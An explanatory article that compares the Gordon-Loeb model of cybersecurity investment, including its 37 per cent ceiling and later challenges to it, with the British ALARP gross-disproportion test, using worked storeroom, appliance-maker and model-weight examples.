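# How much to spend on cybersecurity: the Gordon-Loeb model and the ALARP gross disproportion test compared

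## Two rules for deciding how much protection is enough

Organisations that hold something valuable or dangerous have to decide how much to spend on protecting it. Locks, guards, software and inspections all lower the chance of harm, but none eliminates it. Each addition also tends to cost more and achieve less than the one before, so at some point the organisation has to stop. Security economists and British safety regulators each have a rule for when to stop, and the two rules give different answers.

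Security economics studies spending on protecting information. Its best-known rule for how much to spend comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, professors of accounting at the University of Maryland. They treated security as an investment and concluded that a firm should spend only a small fraction of the loss it expects from a breach. In the two broad families of cases they analysed, that fraction never exceeded about 37 per cent.

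British safety law requires employers to reduce the risks they create for workers and the public to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator of workplace safety in Great Britain, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that a measure can be reasonably practicable even when it costs more than the benefit it brings. An employer under ALARP may therefore have to keep spending well past the point where a firm that follows Gordon and Loeb would stop because more protection would cost more than it saves.

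### A storeroom with three locks

Suppose a company keeps $100,000 of stock in a storeroom. Each year there is a 40 per cent chance that a burglar tries the door and, with the current door, a 50 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds. The company's *expected loss* is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, which here is 0.4 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $20,000 a year. This is an average over many years. The company loses nothing in roughly four years out of five and $100,000 in the other.

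Gordon and Loeb treat the $20,000 expected loss as the product of two factors. The *vulnerability*, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm buys no further security, here 0.5. The *potential loss*, L, is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage a successful one would do, here 0.4 × $100,000, or $40,000. They keep the factors separate because they assume that spending on security can reduce the chance that an attack succeeds but not the chance that one occurs.

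The company can fit up to three locks on the door, and the table shows the yearly cost of each. It buys them in the order shown, so each lock's benefit is what it adds to the locks already fitted.

| Lock | Yearly cost | Chance an attempt then succeeds | Expected loss remaining | Expected loss this lock removes | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | $20,000 | – | – |
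| Deadbolt | $1,000 | 25% | $10,000 | $10,000 | 0.1 |
| Keypad lock | $2,000 | 15% | $6,000 | $4,000 | 0.5 |
| Fingerprint lock | $4,000 | 10% | $4,000 | $2,000 | 2 |

The company does best by buying only the deadbolt and the keypad lock, which together cost $3,000 and remove $14,000 of expected loss, leaving it $11,000 better off. Adding the fingerprint lock costs another $4,000 but removes only $2,000 more. All three locks then cost $7,000 and remove $16,000, which still leaves the company $9,000 better off, so the loss on the fingerprint lock is easy to miss because the deadbolt saves so much more than it costs.

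Economists therefore separate the *total* cost and benefit of a security programme from its *marginal* cost and benefit, which are the cost of the next unit of protection and the expected loss it removes. Comparing the totals shows whether the programme is better than nothing, but the marginal figures are needed to tell whether it has grown past the point where more protection is worth the cost.

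The falling benefits in the table are typical, or at least economists assume they are. In *Cybersecurity Risk* (2024), a short account of the model for general readers, Gordon lists diminishing returns among its few basic assumptions. Benefits fall partly because a sensible company starts with the measure that does the most good for the money, in this case the deadbolt.

Comparing the locks on expected loss alone also assumes that the company is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome and not about how widely outcomes vary. Gordon and Loeb illustrate this with two investments. One is equally likely to gain $200,000 or lose $100,000. The other is equally likely to gain $40,000 or $60,000. Both average a gain of $50,000, so a risk-neutral investor has no preference between them, although only the first can lose money.

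Many people would take the safer investment, for the same reason they buy insurance that costs more than their expected loss. A risk-neutral company is indifferent between paying a certain $20,000 each year and running a one-in-five chance each year of losing $100,000. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost its stock might well prefer the certain payment, and so have good reason to fit the fingerprint lock. Gordon and Loeb think risk neutrality is a fair assumption for most security problems but not for immense losses, and they note that the best level of spending rises as the decision-maker becomes more averse to risk.

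### The rules themselves

The economic rule is to keep buying protection until the next dollar spent reduces expected loss by only a dollar. The storeroom company cannot buy locks a dollar at a time, so it applies the rule to whole locks and buys each one that reduces expected loss by at least its cost. It therefore buys only the deadbolt and the keypad lock.

In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), Gordon, Loeb and Zhou apply the rule to a fictional maker of household appliances, which spends in steps of $1 million. A breach of one of its databases would cost the firm $100 million, and the chance of a breach is 20 per cent, so the expected loss is $20 million. They assume that the first million halves the chance of a breach, which saves $10 million. On the same assumptions, the second million saves about $3.3 million, the third about $1.7 million and the fourth exactly $1 million. A fifth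 would save only about $670,000, and each one after that even less, so the firm stops at $4 million and accepts the remaining 4 per cent chance of a breach.

The ALARP rule is to adopt every available measure except those whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove. HSE contrasts this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which an organisation adopts a measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs. Under ALARP, the *duty-holder*, the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk, must adopt the measure unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate, not just greater than the benefits.

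In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five members of staff from bruised knees is plainly grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. Most real decisions fall between these extremes, and HSE concedes that no simple formula settles them. The larger the initial risk, the further the cost must exceed the benefit before HSE considers it grossly disproportionate.

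In most workplaces, nobody does this arithmetic. Inspectors compare what the duty-holder has done with recognised good practice for that kind of risk, and HSE reserves formal cost-benefit analysis for complicated, novel or very hazardous cases. Even in those cases, a calculation alone is not enough to show that the duty-holder has done enough. ALARP is therefore looser than the economic rule, and writing it as a ratio makes it look more exact than it is in practice. The ratio is still the clearest way to see how the two rules differ.

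ALARP covers risks to people, not stolen stock, so suppose the storeroom holds explosives instead, and the $100,000 is a money value for the injuries that would follow a theft. The deadbolt and the keypad lock cost less than the harm they prevent, so the company fits them under either rule. The fingerprint lock costs twice as much as the harm it prevents, so the company doesn't fit it under the economic rule. Under ALARP, the company has to fit it unless a ratio of two to one counts as grossly disproportionate. The rules of thumb that HSE reports for risks to the public range from 2 to 10, so the company would probably have to fit the lock.

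Some specialists doubt that the two approaches need to conflict. *ALARP* mainly aims to reconcile the principle with conventional cost-benefit analysis, and its summary attributes the gross-disproportion reading to "some regulatory agencies". The phrase "reasonably practicable" does not mention gross disproportion, and a country could in principle keep the phrase but weigh costs against benefits without that test.

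### Why 37 per cent and a disproportion factor do not compare

The Gordon-Loeb model is well known for its 37 per cent ceiling, and the ALARP test for its *disproportion factor*, d, the ratio of cost to benefit above which a duty-holder may refuse a measure. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view from the association of British onshore pipeline operators, treats a measure as not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds this factor. With a factor of 1, the test is ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

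Gordon and Loeb's 37 per cent ceiling cannot be compared directly with a disproportion factor, because the two are fractions of different things. The ceiling compares everything the firm newly spends with the whole of the loss it expected beforehand. A disproportion factor compares the cost of one measure with the part of the loss which that measure removes. A British regulator working with a factor of 3 would demand up to three dollars per dollar of loss removed, but this does not mean the regulator would demand about eight times as much spending as Gordon and Loeb's maximum of 37 cents per dollar of expected loss.

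An economist following the marginal rule will pay up to a dollar to remove a dollar of expected loss. Total spending is still much lower than total expected loss, because the early purchases remove many dollars of loss for each dollar spent and the firm leaves alone the part of the risk that is most expensive to remove. The appliance maker spends a fifth of its expected loss in total, yet its fourth million only just breaks even. A disproportion factor of 3 should therefore be compared with 1, so the British rule in that case allows three times as much spending per dollar of loss removed on the last measure, not eight times as much.

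A purchase can keep total spending under the 37 per cent ceiling and still not be worth making. The deadbolt and the keypad lock together cost 15 per cent of the company's original expected loss. Adding the fingerprint lock raises the total to 35 per cent, which is still under the ceiling, but the economic rule rejects that lock. A company that treated the ceiling as its budget would therefore overspend.

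The ceiling can also be too low. If the only protection on sale were a $10,000 vault door that made the storeroom virtually burglar-proof, it would cost half the expected loss but still be well worth buying, because it would reduce that loss by nearly $20,000. Gordon and Loeb's ceiling does not cover this case because they assume that a firm can increase its spending smoothly, with no large fixed cost to pay first. They derived the ceiling by adding assumptions like this to the marginal rule, which still holds when those assumptions fail.

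A disproportion factor doesn't determine total spending either. Suppose that, after fitting all three locks, the company could hire a night guard for $30,000 a year, which would cut the remaining expected loss from $4,000 to $1,000. The guard costs ten times the benefit, so with a factor of 10 the company would have to hire the guard. It would then be spending $37,000 a year to reduce an expected loss that was originally $20,000. The economic rule could never require spending more than the original expected loss, because security can't save more than that. Comparing the total spending required by the two rules takes a full list of the available measures, with the cost and effect of each.

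### Model weights

The storeroom company bears its own loss, knows roughly how large it is and can restock afterwards. None of this is safe to assume when someone steals the *weights* of an advanced AI model, the numbers it learned in training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, whereas a thief would need only the model's basic design and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The owner cannot recall copies that others have made, and RAND counted at least one leading model that had already leaked irreversibly. The harm may be very large. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the model's safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. Much of the harm may also fall on people whom the thief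 or a later user attacks with the model, and who had no say in how well the company guarded it. Gordon and Loeb's calculation counts only the firm's own loss, while the duty in British safety law extends to the public.

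## The Gordon-Loeb model of 2002

In the model, one firm decides once how much extra to spend on protecting one body of information, which Gordon and Loeb call an *information set*. This might be a customer list, a strategic plan or a company website. In a breach, a competitor might read the plan, the firm might make bad decisions because an intruder has altered its data, or customers might be unable to reach the website to buy.

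### What the firm knows and what it chooses

The potential loss, L, is the probability that someone attempts a breach, t, multiplied by the money the firm would lose in a breach, λ (lambda), so L = tλ. The firm cannot change t or λ. Multiplying L by the vulnerability, v, gives vL, the expected loss before any new spending.

Gordon and Loeb admit that treating t as fixed is a simplification. If every employee with access to the information counts as a threat, for example, the firm can reduce the threat by giving fewer people access. They also allow for only one threat, because the probabilities of loss from several threats can't simply be added. Suppose two independent attacks have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, each would succeed one time in ten, and a second breach does no further damage. The chance of a loss is then 16.28 per cent, slightly below the 17 per cent that adding would give.

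The firm's only decision is z, the amount of new money it spends on security. The *breach probability function*, S(z,v), is the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z. Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about it:

- A1: Information that is completely invulnerable stays that way whatever the firm spends, so S(z,0) = 0. Their example is a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, where its owner cannot use it either.
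- A2: If the firm spends nothing new, the vulnerability stays where it was, so S(0,v) = v.
- A3: Each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. With enough money the firm can bring the probability as close to zero as it likes, though never all the way.

A3 implies that even the first dollar buys some protection. That is plausible for a firm that already has firewalls and IT staff, who can give a little more time to security, but less plausible for a firm starting from nothing. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) stress in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* that z covers only spending beyond the existing protection. A firm that sets z at zero keeps whatever security it had.

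### The best amount to spend

Spending z lowers the probability of a successful attack from v to S(z,v), so it removes [v − S(z,v)]L of expected loss. Subtracting the cost leaves the net benefit:

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

A risk-neutral firm chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. Because of A3, the net benefit has a single peak. The best amount, z*, is at the peak, where

−S_z(z*,v)L = 1

S_z is the change in the probability of a breach per extra dollar spent. It is negative because spending lowers the probability, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. The left side is the expected loss that the next dollar removes, and the right side is that dollar. This is the marginal rule from the storeroom example, applied to spending that can rise a dollar at a time. If the first dollar removes less than a dollar of expected loss, each later dollar will remove even less, and the firm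 should spend nothing new.

It follows that z* is always below vL. A firm that spends the best amount removes more expected loss than it spends, and it cannot remove more than vL. In symbols, 0 < vL − S(z*,v)L − z* < vL − z*.

This result is weak, because few managers would dispute that a firm should not spend more on security than the entire loss it expects. To lower the limit to 37 per cent of that loss, Gordon and Loeb had to specify how fast spending reduces the probability of a breach.

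### Two families of functions and the 37 per cent ceiling

They chose two families of breach probability functions, mostly because the algebra stays manageable. Class I is

S(z,v) = v/(αz+1)^β

where α is greater than zero and β is at least 1. Both numbers measure how much protection a dollar buys. With β = 1, spending 1/α dollars halves the probability of a breach, spending twice as much cuts it to a third, and spending three times as much cuts it to a quarter. These proportions are the same whether the information was well or badly protected to begin with. The best amount to spend is

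z* = [(vβαL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

Class II is

S(z,v) = v^(αz+1)

Here 1/α dollars multiplies the probability of a breach by v. One way to picture this is that the money buys a second barrier exactly as good as the existing protection, and the attacker has to get through both. If the existing protection stops nine attacks in ten, the second barrier cuts the probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If it stops only one in ten, the same money cuts the probability from 90 per cent to 81 per cent. With ln for the natural logarithm, the best amount to spend is

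z* = ln(1/(−αvL ln v))/(α ln v)

Both formulas apply only when the first dollar more than pays for itself. Otherwise the best amount is zero.

Gordon and Loeb found the ceiling by dividing each formula by the expected loss, vL, and working out the largest possible result. In class I, the largest possible share is (β/(β+1))^(β+1). This is 25 per cent when β is 1, about 30 per cent when β is 2 and about 35 per cent when β is 10. As β grows, this maximum approaches 1/e, or 36.79 per cent, without reaching it (e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718).

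Class II has the same ceiling of 1/e. If x stands for −αvL ln v, the best spending as a share of expected loss is (ln x)/x. This share peaks at exactly 1/e when x equals e, so a class II firm can reach the ceiling, but only at that value of x.

Two such different formulas surprisingly share a ceiling, which Gordon and Loeb took as a sign that the result was fairly robust. The ceiling doesn't depend on how productive security spending is, since α can be any positive number. They report that a third family has the same ceiling, and that in class I the ceiling holds even if part of the vulnerability can't be reduced by spending. But they left open whether it holds for every function that satisfies A1 to A3. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) accordingly limits the ceiling to the two families and notes that Willemson later constructed functions for which the best amount to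 spend approaches half the expected loss.

### A worked example

Gordon and Loeb illustrate class I with β = 1, α = 0.00001 and a potential loss L of $400,000. With these values of α and β, the first $100,000 of spending would halve the probability of a breach.

Suppose the vulnerability is 0.5, so the firm expects to lose $200,000. The product vβαL is 0.5 × 1 × 0.00001 × $400,000, which is 2. Since β is 1, the formula calls for the square root of 2, which is about 1.41421. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.00001 gives a best spending of $41,421, or 20.7 per cent of the expected loss. (The copy of the paper on ResearchGate attaches these two figures to a vulnerability of 0.52. That is apparently a slip, because at 0.52 the formula gives $44,222 and 21.3 per cent.)

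Spending $41,421 lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from 50 per cent to about 35 per cent. The expected loss falls by $58,579, from $200,000 to $141,421, so the firm is about $17,000 better off after paying for the security. The first dollar spent reduced the expected loss by $2, but a dollar beyond $41,421 would reduce it by only $1, so the firm stops there, with most of its original expected loss remaining.

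The answer is sensitive to the inputs. If the vulnerability were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the first dollar would only break even, so the firm should spend nothing new. The same is true if the vulnerability stays at 0.5 but security is half as productive, with α at 0.000005. If the vulnerability is 1, the best spending is $100,000, which is 25 per cent of the expected loss, the maximum for β = 1.

### When more exposed information gets less money

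In this model, more valuable information or a more likely attack always justifies at least as much spending. Gordon and Loeb's second main finding is that more vulnerable information can justify less, as class II shows.

The table applies the two formulas to the same α and L as before, with β = 1 in class I.

| Vulnerability | Expected loss | Best new spending, class I | Best new spending, class II |
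|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.3 | $120,000 | $9,545 (8.0%) | $30,561 (25.5%) |
| 0.5 | $200,000 | $41,421 (20.7%) | $47,123 (23.6%) |
| 0.7 | $280,000 | $67,332 (24.0%) | $0 |
| 0.9 | $360,000 | $89,737 (24.9%) | $0 |

At a vulnerability of 0.1, the information is already fairly safe and neither class justifies new spending. In class I, spending starts at a vulnerability of 0.25 and keeps rising as vulnerability increases. In class II, it starts at about 0.1, peaks at around $47,000 near the middle of the range and drops back to zero at about 0.7.

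The drop occurs because new protection in class II works only as well as the protection already in place. At a vulnerability of 0.9, the first dollar reduces the expected loss by 38 cents, against $3.60 in class I. Spending $100,000 would cut the probability of a successful attack from 90 per cent to 81 per cent, which reduces the expected loss by $36,000. The firm does better to spend nothing and accept the expected loss of $360,000.

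Gordon and Loeb give the real-world example of a firm that plans to sell one of its business units. So many people inside and outside the firm may know of the plan that it is almost public knowledge, and having to monitor them all could make even a mild improvement in secrecy too expensive. Gordon and Loeb suggest that managers sort their information into low, middle and high vulnerability and normally concentrate on the middle group.

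That advice depends on the choice of class II, and Gordon and Loeb do not show that real security behaves this way. It also depends on the stakes, because the upper range of vulnerabilities that justify no spending shrinks as the information becomes more valuable. If L were $4 million instead of $400,000, with the same α, class II would justify new spending up to a vulnerability of about 0.97.

Spending can also fall as vulnerability rises for the opposite reason, because a smaller sum already removes most of the risk. The fictional appliance maker in *Investing in Cybersecurity* spends $4 million on a database worth $100 million with a 20 per cent chance of a breach, but the best amount to spend on an equally valuable one with an 80 per cent chance is only $3 million. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou assume that spending reduces the risk more where the weaknesses are greatest, so $3 million cuts the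 80 per cent chance to 1.25 per cent. A fourth million would reduce the expected loss by only about $610,000. The three also cite a study by Tanaka and colleagues as empirical support for the finding that spending does not always rise with vulnerability.

### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb make the exclusion that matters most for very harmful breaches early in the paper, when they define λ. They assume that λ is finite and smaller than "some very large number", M, and say they do not intend the model for national or public assets, or for other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. They do not consider risk neutrality realistic above M.

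Gordon and Loeb never put a figure on M, so a firm has to judge for itself whether its losses are too large for the model. Since risk aversion raises the best level of spending, the formulas will tend to give too low a figure for anyone who fears a catastrophe. The shortfall depends on how risk-averse the decision-maker is, which they did not analyze. Estimating the size of a huge loss is a separate problem, which they also list among the paper's limitations.

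The 37 per cent ceiling can also fail when there are new fixed costs, as it did with the vault door. If the firm has to pay a fixed sum F before any spending takes effect, total spending as a share of expected loss rises by F/vL. The class I firm with a vulnerability of 0.9 does best to spend $89,737. If it first had to pay $60,000 to set up a security team, its total would be about $150,000, or 42 per cent of its expected loss, but it would still be about $20,000 better off than if it did nothing. If the fixed cost were large enough, any new spending would lose money.

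The model's inputs are also hard to estimate. Gordon and Loeb know of no simple procedure for estimating the probability of an attack or the vulnerability of an information set. In the 2016 article, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou add that there is no absolute procedure for estimating how productive new spending will be, which α and β are supposed to capture. They recommend the model as a complement to business judgment because they consider systematic estimates better than ad hoc ones. That seems fair, but with inputs this uncertain, a result such as $41,421 looks far more precise than it could be in practice.

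The 2002 model also leaves out outsiders' losses, purchases that protect several information sets at once, and conflicts of interest between senior managers and the head of information security. It assumes that attackers do not change their strategy when the firm improves its defences. It covers only a single period, so a firm cannot use it to decide when to spend. Callegaro and colleagues have since extended it to attacks that arrive in bursts, with a firm that adjusts its spending as they come. In their numerical results, adjusting spending works better than following a fixed plan.

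### The 37 per cent figure as a budget rule

Most people who cite the ceiling leave out these conditions. Active Cyber (2026), a security blog, summarises the model as finding that the best investment typically should not exceed about 37 per cent of expected losses, with only the word "typically" to indicate that there are exceptions. The blog also counts more than 2,100 citations of the paper on Google Scholar and reports that the Council of Better Business Bureaus recommended the model as a useful guide in a 2017 report for small businesses.

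The 37 per cent ceiling comes from algebra. The 2002 paper contains no data from firms that tried the model, and it ends with a call for research into whether organisations invest in this way. Batchellor (2016), on IBM's security blog, nevertheless says that the researchers used their model on real-life scenarios, and presents the figure under the heading "The Magic Number". Batchellor does pass on the warning about catastrophic losses, which many others omit.

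Batchellor then gives $4 million as the average cost of a breach. The ceiling is about 37 per cent of the expected loss, which depends on the likelihood of a breach as well as its cost. With a one-in-ten chance of a breach, the expected loss is $400,000 and the ceiling is about $147,000. Applying 37 per cent to the full $4 million would wrongly give a budget of about $1.5 million. Gordon and Loeb remark that security vendors tend to emphasise potential losses, and that expected losses are typically ten times smaller.

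Treating the ceiling as a target leads to overspending, as with the storeroom's fingerprint lock. Sometimes the right amount of new spending is zero, as it is in the class I example for a firm with a vulnerability of 0.2 and an expected loss of $80,000. Spending up to the ceiling would cost that firm $29,430 and remove about $18,200 of expected loss.

A subtler mistake is to apply the percentage to the whole security budget. The ceiling applies only to new spending, and it is a share of the loss expected with existing protection in place. The appliance maker's $4 million cut the expected loss on its database from $20 million to $4 million. Suppose the company has to spend $4 million every year to maintain that protection. If it compared this budget with the remaining expected loss, it would find that the two were equal and conclude that it should cut the budget to less than $1.5 million.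 The cut would undo much of the protection that keeps the expected loss down to $4 million.

The model is now spreading to the control of AI systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) has a section applying it to what the book calls action control, which governs what an AI agent may infer, which tools it may use and what actions it may take. The limit of 37 per cent of expected loss still depends on the conditions set in 2002, so an organisation facing a large fixed cost or a potentially catastrophic harm could have good reason to spend more on such controls.

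Gordon and Loeb have become less strict about where the 37 per cent figure applies, at least as their university presents their work. *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, describes a new paper by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou that offers the model to executives as a benchmark for setting budgets as AI makes attacks more frequent and more damaging. According to the announcement, budgets should "generally" stay within 37 per cent of expected losses. It describes catastrophic losses as difficult to quantify, whereas Gordon and Loeb excluded them from the model in 2002.

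## Challenges to the 37 per cent ceiling

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 per cent ceiling holds for every breach probability function that satisfies their assumptions A1 to A3. Jan Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) showed that it does not, by constructing functions for which a firm should spend nearly half its expected loss.

### A curve that breaks the ceiling

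Willemson's function is

S(z,v) = v(1 − z/b)^k

for any spending z below b, and zero from b onwards. Here b is the sum that buys complete security, and k, which is greater than 1, sets the shape of the curve. With k close to 1, the breach probability falls in almost a straight line until it reaches zero. With a larger k, most of the fall comes early.

The marginal rule then gives a best spending of

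z* = b[1 − (b/(kvL))^(1/(k−1))]

The share of expected loss that this represents depends on b. If complete security is cheap, the firm buys most of it for a small sum, and if it is very expensive, the firm buys little. The share is largest in between, when b equals k((k−1)/k)^(k−1) times the expected loss. The firm then spends b/k, and its spending as a share of expected loss is

z*/vL = ((k−1)/k)^(k−1)

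| k | Largest optimal share of expected loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 38.7% |
| 3 | 44.4% |
| 2 | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 57.7% |
| 1.1 | 78.7% |
| 1.01 | 95.5% |

As k grows, the share falls towards 1/e but never reaches it, so for every k there is some price of complete security at which the firm should exceed the ceiling. If k = 3, the expected loss is $200,000 and complete security costs $266,667, the firm does best to spend $88,889, or 44.4 per cent of its expected loss. This reduces the expected loss to about $59,300 and leaves the firm about $51,900 better off than if it had spent nothing.

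The function does not quite satisfy A3, which requires that the breach probability never reach zero. Willemson fixes this by cutting the curve off somewhere between b/k and b and attaching a tail that approaches zero without reaching it. The best level of spending lies before the cut, so it does not change.

A3 also requires the second derivative of S to be continuous, which means that the slope's rate of change cannot jump. The function above meets this condition only if k is greater than 2, so Willemson gives 50 per cent as the limit within the original assumptions. He argues that diminishing returns do not require the condition. Without it, k can approach 1 and the share can approach 100 per cent.

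There is no need to drop the condition. When k is between 1 and 2, the only problem is at z = b, and Willemson's cut removes that point. A curve with k = 1.1 and a smooth tail satisfies A1 to A3, and a firm facing it could do best by spending 79 per cent of its expected loss. The only limit that A1 to A3 guarantee is that a firm should spend less than its expected loss.

### The condition under which the ceiling holds

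Six years later, two mathematicians proved that the ceiling holds whenever S is *log-convex* in z, meaning that the logarithm of S is a convex function of spending. Lelarge (2012) gave a proof in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, and Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, credit Yuliy Baryshnikov with proving the same result independently.

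Log-convexity is a stricter form of diminishing returns than A3. A3 requires each extra dollar to cut the breach probability by fewer percentage points than the dollar before, while log-convexity requires that no dollar cut the *remaining* probability by a larger proportion than the dollar before. Both of Gordon and Loeb's families meet this condition, since the proportion falls as spending rises in class I and stays constant in class II. Willemson's curve does not, because the proportion rises as spending approaches b. In the example with k = 3, the first $10,000 removes about 11 per cent of the risk, but after the firm has spent $88,889, another $10,000 would remove about 16 per cent of what is left.

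The proof is short. Let x be the expected loss that remains at the best level of spending, so x = S(z*,v)L.

1. At that level, the next dollar removes one dollar of expected loss. Since x dollars remain, it removes a proportion 1/x.
2. By log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion.
3. Undoing all z* dollars of spending would therefore multiply the remaining loss by at least e^(z*/x). It would also bring the loss back to vL, so vL ≥ x·e^(z*/x).
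4. For any number u, e^u is at least e·u. Putting z*/x in place of u shows that x·e^(z*/x) is at least e·z*. So vL ≥ e·z*, and z* is at most vL/e.

The two sides in the last step are equal only when z* = x. A firm at the ceiling therefore spends 37 per cent of its original expected loss, still expects to lose another 37 per cent, and is better off by the remaining 26 per cent.

*The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) describes log-convexity as a necessary condition for the ceiling. Lelarge's theorem shows only that it is sufficient. A breach-probability curve could depart slightly from log-convexity over a short stretch and still never justify spending more than 37 per cent of the expected loss.

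### Layers and entrances

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity in practice. Suppose a firm can choose from several protections, each of which multiplies the probability of a loss by some fraction. If the protections work independently and an attacker has to get past all of them, the fractions multiply. A sensible firm starts with the protections that remove the largest proportion of the risk per dollar, so later ones remove smaller proportions per dollar. If the firm can also buy part of a protection for part of the price, the resulting curve is log-convex. Lelarge concedes that firms often have to buy whole units.

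The argument works for defences in layers, but not when the attacker can choose between several entrances. Suppose a firm keeps copies of a customer list on five servers and expects to lose $200,000. An intruder will pick one server at random, and it costs $30,000 to make a server virtually impregnable. Securing each server removes $40,000 of expected loss, so the firm should secure all five. It then spends $150,000, or 75 per cent of its expected loss, and is $50,000 better off. The first $30,000 removes a fifth of the risk, the second removes a quarter of what is left, and the last removes virtually all the remaining risk. This pattern is close to Willemson's curve with k near 1.

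A more careful intruder would look for an unsecured server, so the first four purchases would achieve nothing and the fifth would remove almost the whole $200,000. The full package is still worth $150,000, but a firm that judged the servers one at a time would reject the first and never get to the fifth. Because returns increase, both A3 and log-convexity fail.

The economist Kjell Hausken had already found that the best spending can exceed 37 per cent of expected loss with functions of this general kind. Krutilla and colleagues report that he tried concave, convex, logistic and linear functions, and that the non-convex ones can break the ceiling. With a logistic function, the breach probability falls slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They also report that the choice of function affects whether the best spending changes smoothly with vulnerability or jumps. Willemson considered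 these examples too far from the original model to settle Gordon and Loeb's question, because they abandon its assumption of diminishing returns. That objection has little force for a firm that has to secure five servers, because its returns may not diminish.

A fixed cost F also breaks log-convexity, because the breach probability starts to fall only after the firm has paid F. As with the security team in the previous section, F adds F/vL to the share spent, and the firm should go ahead as long as F is smaller than the net benefit of the spending that follows. For a firm that would otherwise be at the ceiling, that net benefit is 26 per cent of expected loss, so its total spending could reach 63 per cent. The total could be higher where a small amount of further spending removes nearly all the risk, because a larger F would then be worth paying. Ebel and Mitra leave to future research the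 question of where in cybersecurity fixed costs are large enough to matter.

### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb represent the attacker as a fixed probability. Ebel and Mitra instead model an attacker who weighs costs and gains, adapting a model that RAND researchers proposed around 1951 for deploying weapons.

The firm moves first. Its spending lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds from v to s. The attacker knows s and decides how many attempts, y, to make. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, a later version of the work, suggest that the attacker could estimate s by reconnaissance. Each attempt costs c, and a breach is worth G to the attacker. Since the chance that at least one of y independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1−s)^y, the attacker chooses y to maximise

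G[1 − (1−s)^y] − cy

If s is at most 1 − e^(−c/G), no attack is worth its cost. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that brings s down to this level the *price of deterrence*.

In one of their examples, a breach costs the firm $100,000 and is worth the same to the attacker, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. The firm's spending works as in class II, with α = 0.0001. The table applies their formulas to a firm with a vulnerability of 0.7. The number of attempts can be a fraction because the model treats attempts as a continuous measure of effort.

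| Firm's spending | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 2.1 | 92% | $91,700 |
| $25,700 (best against a single certain attempt) | 28% | 3.6 | 70% | $95,300 |
| $55,900 (price of deterrence) | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | $55,900 |

The middle row is the Gordon-Loeb answer for a firm that expects exactly one attempt. Against an attacker who responds, it is worse than spending nothing, because the attacker makes up for the harder target by trying more often. Only when s falls further does the attacker's effort shrink. (The attacker has a 1/e ceiling too. The number of attempts never exceeds about 37 per cent of G/c, the number at which the attempts would cost as much as a breach is worth.)

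Deterrence costs this firm 61 per cent of the $91,700 it would otherwise expect to lose. The cost rises with vulnerability, and at a vulnerability of about 0.8 it reaches roughly $94,000, which is as much as the firm would expect to lose without deterrence. A more vulnerable firm does best to spend nothing. Ebel and Mitra conclude that a risk-neutral firm may rationally spend almost as much as the full damage from a breach. With class I functions, the best choice is sometimes to spend an intermediate amount that reduces attacks without stopping them.

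Class II functions are log-convex, so the ceiling would hold if the attacker made exactly one attempt. With two or more attempts, even a fixed number, the overall chance of a breach is no longer log-convex in spending, and the ceiling can fail. If the attacker also responds to the firm's defences, the overall chance of a breach reaches zero at a finite level of spending, as in Willemson's example.

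The result depends heavily on knowing what the attacker wants. If the firm in the table pays $55,900 for deterrence but a breach is worth $200,000 to the attacker, the attacker will make about seven attempts and have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. Ebel and Mitra point out that either side could gain by spreading false estimates of the stakes. They also assume an attacker who cares about money and behaves rationally, and suggest a worst-case analysis for other attackers. The model is still a strong argument against half-measures when attackers can cheaply try again.

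### Spending over time

The 2002 model covers a single period, which in effect means that the firm uses up all the security it buys in that period. Krutilla and colleagues instead assume that software, equipment and skills last for years but lose a fraction δ of their value each year. At an interest rate of r, another dollar of security assets is then worth buying if it reduces expected annual losses by only r + δ dollars. The original formula is the special case in which r + δ equals 1.

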